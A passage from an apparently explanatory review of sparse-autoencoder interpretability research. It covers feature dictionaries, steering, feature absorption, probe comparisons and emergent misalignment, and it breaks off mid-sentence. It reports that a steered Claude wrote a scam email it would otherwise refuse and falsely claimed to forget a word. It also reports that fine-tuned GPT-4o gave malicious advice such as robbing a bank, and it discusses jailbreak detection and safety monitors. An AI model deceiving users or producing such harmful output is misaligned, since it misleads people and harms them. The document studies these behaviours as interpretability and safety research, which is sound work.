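Researchers had warned early on that a dictionary might take more computation to train than the model it describes. Google DeepMind (2024) put the computation for the whole suite at about 15 percent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the generation of that model's distillation labels (training targets produced by another model). A dictionary with a million features on the smallest model's residual stream has about 4.8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model. It still took less computation to train because it trained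 on only 16 billion tokens, whereas language models of that generation trained on trillions.

The warning may still be right about a complete dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had, and they called this untenable without more efficient algorithms. The laboratories could carry out these runs because they attempted a much smaller job than the one Elhage and colleagues had described.

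### Features shared across languages and images

The best-known feature in the Claude dictionaries responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The Anthropic team also tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

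The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Some features activate on almost any image, so the team filtered out those that also activated on a picture of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction belongs to the model, because an autoencoder that had only recorded regularities in its training text would not be expected to respond to a photograph.

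OpenAI's group also found features in GPT-4 that respond to one concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But it reported that many randomly sampled feature activations did not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. The group trained its autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show some of GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

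Templeton and colleagues measured how specific four of their features were by asking Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently matched the description and weak ones matched it less often, as in the one-layer study. Because the team had picked those four for being easy to describe, it also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were significantly easier to explain. For 82 percent of the features it checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the features were not just copies of neurons.

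### A feature for mistakes in code

The team ran a series of tests to narrow down what one feature meant. The feature fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it responded to more than spelling mistakes in code.

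The team then fixed the feature's activation at a high value on a correct program, and Claude predicted an error message. When the team fixed it at a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. When the team also added an extra prompt symbol to the end of the input, Claude rewrote the line correctly, although this last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

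Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. It also fires on the name of a function that only calls another function, if that other function adds, but not if it multiplies. When the team switched this feature on for a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered that the program prints 3. A list of example texts would not have established this, because the same name can refer to addition in one program and multiplication in another.

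### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

In the most famous experiment, Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a transport infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The team had interpreted both features only from the text that activates them, so the effects on Claude's output tested those interpretations, and they matched.

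However, these values are far outside the normal range. The experiment shows that pushing activations hard in one direction changes the output predictably. It doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength, or how much of the model's normal behavior depends on it.

Switching features off is a better test of normal behavior. The team gave Claude a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer, Sacramento, requires working out that he played in Los Angeles, which is in California. The team set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the score for "Sacramento" compared with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers.

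A researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. When the team asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if they represent steps in finding the capital. The team described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found only features close to the input or the output.

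### Safety-related features and how to read them

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to possible harm, and found ones for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy, and people who bide their time before a betrayal. Many of these changed Claude's behavior as expected when amplified. With the flattery feature set to five times its maximum activation, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. With the scam feature set to ten times its maximum, it wrote a fraudulent email it would otherwise have refused to write.

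In a case study of dishonesty, the team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, though a transformer cannot erase part of its input on request. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the team set this feature to twice its maximum value, Claude gave the word and said it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The result suggests how monitoring might one day work, but it comes from one simple prompt, and the team already knew that the original answer was false.

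"Scaling Monosemanticity" repeatedly warns readers not to conclude too much from features that represent harmful behavior. As Elhage and colleagues had already noted, a model will represent the bad behavior that people write about, and representing a lie is different from telling one. When the team asked Claude about itself, a feature for AI escaping human control was among those that became active. This could be alarming, but Claude might also use the feature to explain that it was trained to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any feature was "actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be.

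The design of the experiments justifies these warnings. Steering shows that a feature can cause a behavior, but a safety monitor would require that the behavior never occur without the feature. The team measured how often a feature's concept was present when the feature fired, but found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. The team left the second question open, apart from simple checks such as the Wikipedia sentences.

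### What the reconstructions left out

All three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The largest was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about 4.4 times as many living features, because most of its features were dead.

OpenAI's group measured how much such gaps worsened the language model's predictions. It replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded the new prediction loss. It then estimated that a model of the GPT-4 type would need only 10 percent of GPT-4's training computation to reach that loss.

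On the older measure, loss recovered, the same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent. An example with invented losses shows why both figures are correct. If GPT-4's loss is 2.00 when intact, 12.00 with the layer set to zero, and 2.18 with the reconstruction, then the reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10.00-point increase, or 98.2 percent. But each further reduction in loss takes a large multiple of the compute, so an increase of 0.18 could be equivalent to a tenfold cut in training compute. Bricken and colleagues had acknowledged that zeroing a layer is a weak baseline, and it is even weaker here because zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly all the information passed to later layers.

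The 10 percent figure is more informative, but it is an average over all text. It could be the same whether the model became slightly worse at everything or lost a few rare abilities entirely. The second would be more serious for safety.

The group also tried a less compute-intensive version of the stricter test that Bricken and colleagues had proposed but not run. It ran GPT-2 small using feature activations predicted only from the token patterns it had extracted automatically. In the best case, this did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. But it still lost most of what the autoencoder had captured, so the patterns explained only a small part of what the features do. English descriptions might do better, but testing them at this scale required too much compute.

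Gemma Scope's reconstructions worked best on formulaic mathematics exercises and worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that this was because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English. A feature that works across languages, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary covers other languages well.

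### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more directly by giving Claude a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five features most active on the phrase's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Claude could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

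The team then compared coverage with how often a concept appears in text. It used between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated their frequency by searching for their names in data similar to the autoencoder's training text. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of living features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million living features, that is roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. After the team adjusted for the number of living features, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

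This regularity allows a rough estimate of the computation needed to train a more complete dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must also grow 83-fold, and computation would rise about 7,000-fold. If data grew at the slower rate that OpenAI's group measured on GPT-4, computation would rise about 1,500-fold. But the group noted that this slower trend must eventually break down, because each feature would end up with almost no data to learn from.

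Because the autoencoder and Claude trained on similar text, the coverage test can't show whether a rare concept is missing because the autoencoder seldom saw it or because Claude seldom saw it. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone could still monitor that concept, but would first have to know which combination to look for.

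### Feature splitting and the idea of one true set

Larger dictionaries add new concepts and also divide old ones. Bricken and colleagues first described this feature splitting in their one-layer model, where a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Features also split in Claude, where one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

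Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an idealized set of features, in which similar features point in similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each cluster of similar features with one broad feature. If so, splitting broad features into narrower ones is harmless, and larger dictionaries come closer to the idealized set.

Researchers can test the conjecture's consequences. A broad feature should cover everything its narrower versions cover. At some point, features should stop breaking down into simpler ones. Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations, should contain mostly the same features.

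Even before those tests, Lieberum and colleagues raised a concern that had also come up with the Othello results: because of the sparsity penalty, a wide dictionary may learn common combinations of existing features instead of new ones. To help others study this, they released a series of dictionaries for the same layers, doubling in size from 16,384 to 524,288 features.

### Feature absorption

The first of these expectations failed in September 2024. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied pairs of features in which one implies the other, such as a feature for the word "short" and a feature for words that start with S. It showed that when a dictionary has both, the training loss favors a "starts with S" feature that fires on other S-words but not on "short", rather than both features firing on "short".

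The arithmetic is the same as for the merged pairs in the Othello example. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On the word "short", the activation is p + c. If the dictionary replaces c with (p + c)/√2, it can represent this activation with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy.

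The encoder can easily do this by having the "starts with S" feature read the activation with weights p − c, so that it outputs 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". The combined direction takes no extra space in the dictionary, because "short" always contains the letter S and the pure direction c is therefore never needed. This makes absorption harder to avoid than the Othello pairs, each of which took up an additional feature. Penalizing the number of active features instead of their sum doesn't help, because absorption still represents "short" with one active feature instead of two.

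Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument in a toy experiment, training an autoencoder with four hidden units on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, broader feature, the broader feature's unit stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present. The other two units were unaffected.

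The same pattern appears in Gemma Scope. One feature in an early layer of the 2-billion-parameter model detects words that start with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, and a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds. This is about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

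To check that the model uses this contribution, they switched off the "short" feature, which greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had this effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that would have been labeled as being about one word.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for words that the probe classifies correctly but the main letter features miss. They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and overlapped with the probe's direction. By this measure, absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for two other model families, and was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably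 undercounts, because it excludes cases in which several features together account for the absorption or the main letter feature fires weakly.

Absorption weakens the map comparison because the broad feature fails to activate on some cases that its description covers. A researcher who reads the strongest examples sees a clean "starts with S" feature and has no hint that it misses "short". Ordinary splitting caused much less trouble. One Gemma Scope dictionary had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l, but both were easy to recognize, and a researcher could use either one or combine them.

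First letters are a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is always known, but few people need to monitor them. There is less direct evidence of absorption for more important concepts. Still, the argument applies to any pair of features in which one implies the other. A general deception feature, for example, would cover many specific kinds of deception, and absorption could stop it from activating on the kinds that have their own features.

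Later designs are meant to prevent absorption. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, about Google DeepMind's successor suite, reports using a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size at once. The smallest must reconstruct the activation without the features that appear only in larger ones. If it contains a "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature, training encourages the "starts with S" feature to fire on the word "short" as well. The announcement claims only that this reduces absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter tests to evaluate a design that builds hierarchies into the dictionary, so the problem remained unsolved two years after Chanin and colleagues described it.

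### Smaller parts and different seeds

Later work also cast doubt on the expectation that features eventually stop breaking down. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one. Many of those directions broke down into understandable parts, which would not be expected if they were basic units. A feature about Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work that also found "starts with E" among Einstein's parts, which is what absorption would produce. They therefore hoped the technique might help undo absorption.

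Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others could only replace existing features that carried similar information. Small dictionaries are thus incomplete, while large ones contain features that are not basic, and no size in between is clearly right. The researchers suggested choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, or looking for other methods if the goal is a unique set of units.

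Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Together they would contain about 1.7 times as many distinct features as one.

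The conjecture could still be true if the model has many more features than either dictionary can hold, and each dictionary contains a different sample of the same true set. The coverage test supports the premise that many features are missing, but it also showed that a concept's frequency largely determines whether it gets a feature. Two dictionaries of equal size should then mostly contain features for the same common concepts, so it is hard to see why they would share so little.

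Choosing a different autoencoder design is a better, though still partial, way to make features consistent across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, while OpenAI's used TopK, which reconstructs activations better. A design that scores better on the usual metrics can therefore produce less reproducible features.

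Paulo and Belrose proposed treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature keeps its value because the evidence for it comes from tests of that one direction. But a researcher who finds no deception feature in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has none. Training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one, or the feature might have been absorbed into another with a different label.

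## 2025 and 2026: whether the learned features proved useful

A dictionary can be useful even if it misses many concepts and divides up the rest differently from one training run to the next. Its usefulness depends on whether a simpler method does the same job. In September 2023, Riggs and Ewart proposed comparing dictionaries with linear probes. The first large comparisons appeared in early 2025, months after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their large dictionaries. Between January and March, three teams reported that the simpler methods did better.

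### Detecting a known concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of detecting a concept in text. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, and drew 500 for each of four layers in the two smaller Gemma 2 models. This meant that Gemma Scope supposedly had a feature for every concept.

Each concept had 144 training passages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and Gemma wrote the other half with no instruction about it. The test set also contained traps, which were passages that used a related word in another sense. If the concept was river banks, a trap might mention a bank that lends money.

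The best method was also one of the simplest. It averages the activations on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the difference as a direction:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The detection score is the dot product of a new activation with w. The group rated each method by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Huben had used the same measure on the Othello model.

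| Detection method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Learned feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| Learned feature with the matching description | 0.695 |

Using the labels to choose the feature closes about 90 percent of the gap between the last row and the first, so most of the failure came from matching features to concepts. Wu and colleagues partly blame the published descriptions, which tend to name particular tokens and miss abstractions. But a method that needs labels to find its feature has lost its main advantage over a probe. The method also chooses from about 16,000 features, and some will fit almost any concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues found with random dictionaries.

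A month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that should favour learned features. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. To test the sparse autoencoder, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them.

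Someone who tries many dictionaries and settings will find one that beats the baseline on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the group simulated a practitioner who chose the best of five standard classifiers for each dataset using separate validation data. They then added the feature-based classifiers to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test results improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

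The group also tested harder conditions, cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipping up to half of the labels. On average, learned features gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. When the test text differed in kind from the training text, they often did worse than plain logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but scored 0.64 after the group translated the test into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase. Not every feature fails this way, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude had worked in six other languages, but a user could not have predicted the failure from the English test.

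Dictionary size, from 16,000 to a million features, made little difference to the classifiers, while sparser dictionaries made them worse. The study also compared eight autoencoder designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024, including gated, TopK and JumpReLU. The main argument for these designs had been better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Newer designs produced slightly better classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

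An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for learned features, and Kantamneni and colleagues could partly explain it. The Anthropic researchers had taken each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, and for the baseline they had done the same with each raw dimension of the activation. A single raw dimension seldom means anything, so its maximum is a poor summary. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to attend to. It uses two learned vectors, q and v, and gives a text the score

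Σₜ softmaxₜ(xₜ·q) (xₜ·v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. Feature-based classifiers that used the whole text won on 19.6 percent of datasets against last-token baselines, but only 8.7 percent once the baselines could use the whole text too. When both sides used only the last token, the features won on 2.2 percent. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe this pattern as typical. Promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted autoencoders to win.

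### A test on harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Several of them had built Gemma Scope and the JumpReLU design, so they had reason to hope for a good result.

The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources. Some prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training. The team expected a classifier built on a few learned features to handle these better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns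 in the training prompts.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single learned feature could fit even the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 features could fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones.

The team then checked whether its own dictionaries had caused the poor results. Gemma Scope was trained on ordinary text, which contains few chatbot conversations. Further training on chat data improved the results but closed only about half the gap. In another test, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the activation itself. With the original dictionary, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered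 most for new jailbreaks.

The baseline scored 0.999 on this task, which left almost no room for a competing method to do better. The task could still show whether a method did worse, and the competing method did score lower.

### Why a labelled probe is hard to beat

A linear probe can use the labels to find the one direction that best separates the two classes. An autoencoder fixes its directions before anyone has named a task, and it chooses them to reconstruct activations. Suppose the direction that identifies harmful requests is an equal blend of ten perpendicular features:

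u = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀)/√10

If the direction that works, u, is an equal mix of ten orthogonal features, any one of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with u. Five of them combined reach about 0.71. A probe can learn u directly, without first identifying the ten features.

Learned features also can't contain more information than the activation, since the encoder computes them from it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give this as a reason to expect autoencoders to do worse at detection than probes on the raw activation. A small set of well-chosen features could still help when labels are scarce, because a classifier on 16 features has 16 weights to set, while a probe on the raw activation has thousands. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with tiny training sets and found that the features didn't help on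 average.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure that even a perfect dictionary should outperform a probe, since "harmful intent" may depend on many concepts and on the judgment of whoever wrote the labels. Their experiment tested both whether the dictionary contains the right concepts and whether a classifier using only a few concepts generalizes better. The second claim could be false for any interpretable method, so a loss to a probe is good evidence about the dictionary's usefulness for detection but weaker evidence about whether its features are real.

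Labels have also become cheap. In AxBench, a generated example cost less than $0.00006. At 144 examples per concept, examples for all 16,000 concepts in one list would cost less than $140. However, this approach needs a list of concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the descriptions of an autoencoder's features.

### Steering towards a known concept

Labels matter less directly in steering. Wu and colleagues gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions and used each method to work a concept into the answers. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

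3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scores zero overall if any of its ratings is zero, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets no credit. Each steering method was scored on half of the instructions, using whichever of 14 strengths had worked best on the other half.

Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer the model, with an average score of 0.894. Learned features averaged 0.165, below difference in means at 0.239 but above the linear probe at 0.098, even though the probe was one of the best detectors. Using labels to choose the features, which had greatly improved detection, made steering slightly worse.

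Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explained why a good detector can be a poor control. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly push the model towards certain words. To find the second kind, they multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens it should promote. They then amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of those tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its value is

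(1 − r/V) p

The feature's output score is this value with the feature amplified minus the value without it.

A feature in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features in early layers generally responded to the input, while those in late layers affected the output, so a researcher who chooses features by the text that activates them may easily pick ones that have little effect on what the model writes.

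Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B with only the features that had an output score of at least 0.1:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Learned features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Learned features, unfiltered, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
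| Learned features, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Their paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the original AxBench scores. But filtering improved the score from their own unfiltered run by 86 percent in one layer and 21 percent in the other, so much of the gain came from something else in the setup. Filtering may also make the benchmark easier. Each AxBench concept has its own feature, so dropping a feature appears to drop its concept from the average, while the published scores for rival methods cover all 500 concepts.

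Jørgensen and Hansen gave a stronger reply in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They replaced the machine-written feature descriptions with labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts. A feature that fired often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others got that label. They also removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions.

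Both replies show that some learned features steer well. Neither measures how often the dictionary has a good feature for a concept that a user needs. The 50 best matches are the concepts the dictionary captures best, and finding them required labelled data.

Feature splitting makes it even harder to choose which features to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe often steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests using several fragments of a split concept together.

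The gap was also wide on a different task, steering a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. In a 2026 benchmark discussed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on the learned features. The two procedures used different layers, so the result favours the raw-activation procedure as a whole but doesn't prove that the dictionary caused the gap.

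### Google DeepMind's cutback

In the same post as the harmful-request experiments, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that their own results would not have been enough to justify the change, but the lack of successes elsewhere persuaded them. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a real advance in interpretability, it should have been easy to find tasks on which they beat simple baselines. The few clear wins involved narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code).

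They still expected autoencoders to help with exploring strange behavior in models, and they mentioned auditing and the study of labelled text as promising uses. But they thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, because such a large investment made most sense if the method was going to transform the rest of interpretability. They had the same doubt about related methods, including transcoders.

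The post also reports that adding a penalty on the square of each feature's firing frequency removed most of the features that fired too often in JumpReLU dictionaries, though it made reconstruction slightly worse. So the team could still make better autoencoders by the old measures, but it no longer thought those measures were the right target. It advised others to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit autoencoders in practical tasks.

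The team planned to study models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and how training changes a model. It did not rule out returning to autoencoders if someone made real progress on the main problems with them.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accepted the negative results but thought those results applied to only one of two kinds of use. In detection and steering, the user already knows which concept to target. In other tasks, the user doesn't know which concept matters and needs the method to suggest it. Training a probe requires labels for a concept, whereas a dictionary gives the user thousands of candidates to search.

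Their main example is a study of what makes readers click on news headlines, by researchers who include some of the same team. The researchers trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, vectors that summarize a whole text, and selected the features that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each selected feature, which turned it into a hypothesis such as "headlines about protest get more clicks". This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

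An unreliable feature does less harm here than in a safety monitor, where the cases it misses would go undetected. Once a feature has suggested the idea of protest, researchers can label the headlines for protest themselves and test the hypothesis without the feature. If the feature missed half of the protest headlines, their labels will correct for it.

The detection studies contain small successes of this kind. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for bad grammar that did not always match the labels in a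 well-known grammar dataset. When they had three language models classify 1,000 of its sentences, the majority answer differed from the label for a quarter of them.

However, an ordinary classifier could have led to both kinds of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that logistic regression also exposed the doubtful grammar labels. They ran another classifier, trained to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most to punctuation because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop, the same flaw a learned feature had pointed to. A dictionary can still separate several causes, whereas the classifier gives only one direction to examine, and free tools for reading a dictionary's features already exist.

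The headline study is the best support for the distinction Peng and colleagues drew, because it compared several methods at discovery and the autoencoder performed best. That support matters because they drew the distinction after the negative results, so it could look like an attempt to rescue the method. A critic can still reply, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, that the most important problems involve known concepts. Discovery also doesn't require dictionaries as large as those of 2024. The headline autoencoder didn't use a chatbot's internal activations, and Smith and colleagues suggest using an open model's dictionary to check data meant for a larger model.

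### What fine-tuning changed in GPT-4o

In June 2025, OpenAI published the most prominent use of a large dictionary to find an unknown cause. Other researchers had found that after further training on code with security flaws, GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

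To find out what had changed, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models. The top 1,000 became the candidates.

Next the team added each candidate's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers while leaving no more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced their bad behavior. This was a partly independent check, because the team had narrowed the list using the features' effects on the original model. The strongest feature represented what the team called a toxic persona.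 It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and in some cases it was active before the model's sampled answers showed a problem.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence for a persona in models' written reasoning. When they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, some of the models described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". The researchers removed the misalignment caused by insecure code without needing a dictionary, by training further on 200 harmless examples.

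The main experiment did not compare the dictionary with another method for finding the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space, which suggests that a simpler comparison of activations might also have found it. The dictionary would then contribute an interpretation of the direction, because researchers can read the text that activates the feature. The 2026 paper identifies a group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares them with random directions. This is a better test of cause, because Wang and colleagues chose their feature by examining models that were already misaligned.

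Steering can also succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which one direction in an activation, a, follows a concept but nothing later in the model uses it, while another direction, b, affects the output but normally stays at zero. Suppose a learned direction is their blend, (a + b)/√2. The activation along this blend rises whenever the concept appears. Adding the blend to an activation also changes the output, but only because it switches on b, which the model wasn't using. So a feature's activation could rise after fine-tuning, and steering with it could work, even if the proposed mechanism is wrong. The toxic persona feature can still be useful as a warning or a control, since those uses depend on what it predicts and how it affects the output.

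### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one place. To explain a model's answer, researchers also need to know how one set of features produces the next through the MLP layers between them. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features, so it can stand in for the layer.

This makes some connections easy to calculate. Suppose feature i in an early transcoder has activation fᵢ. It adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. A feature j in a later transcoder reads the stream with encoder weights eⱼ, so the direct contribution from i to j is

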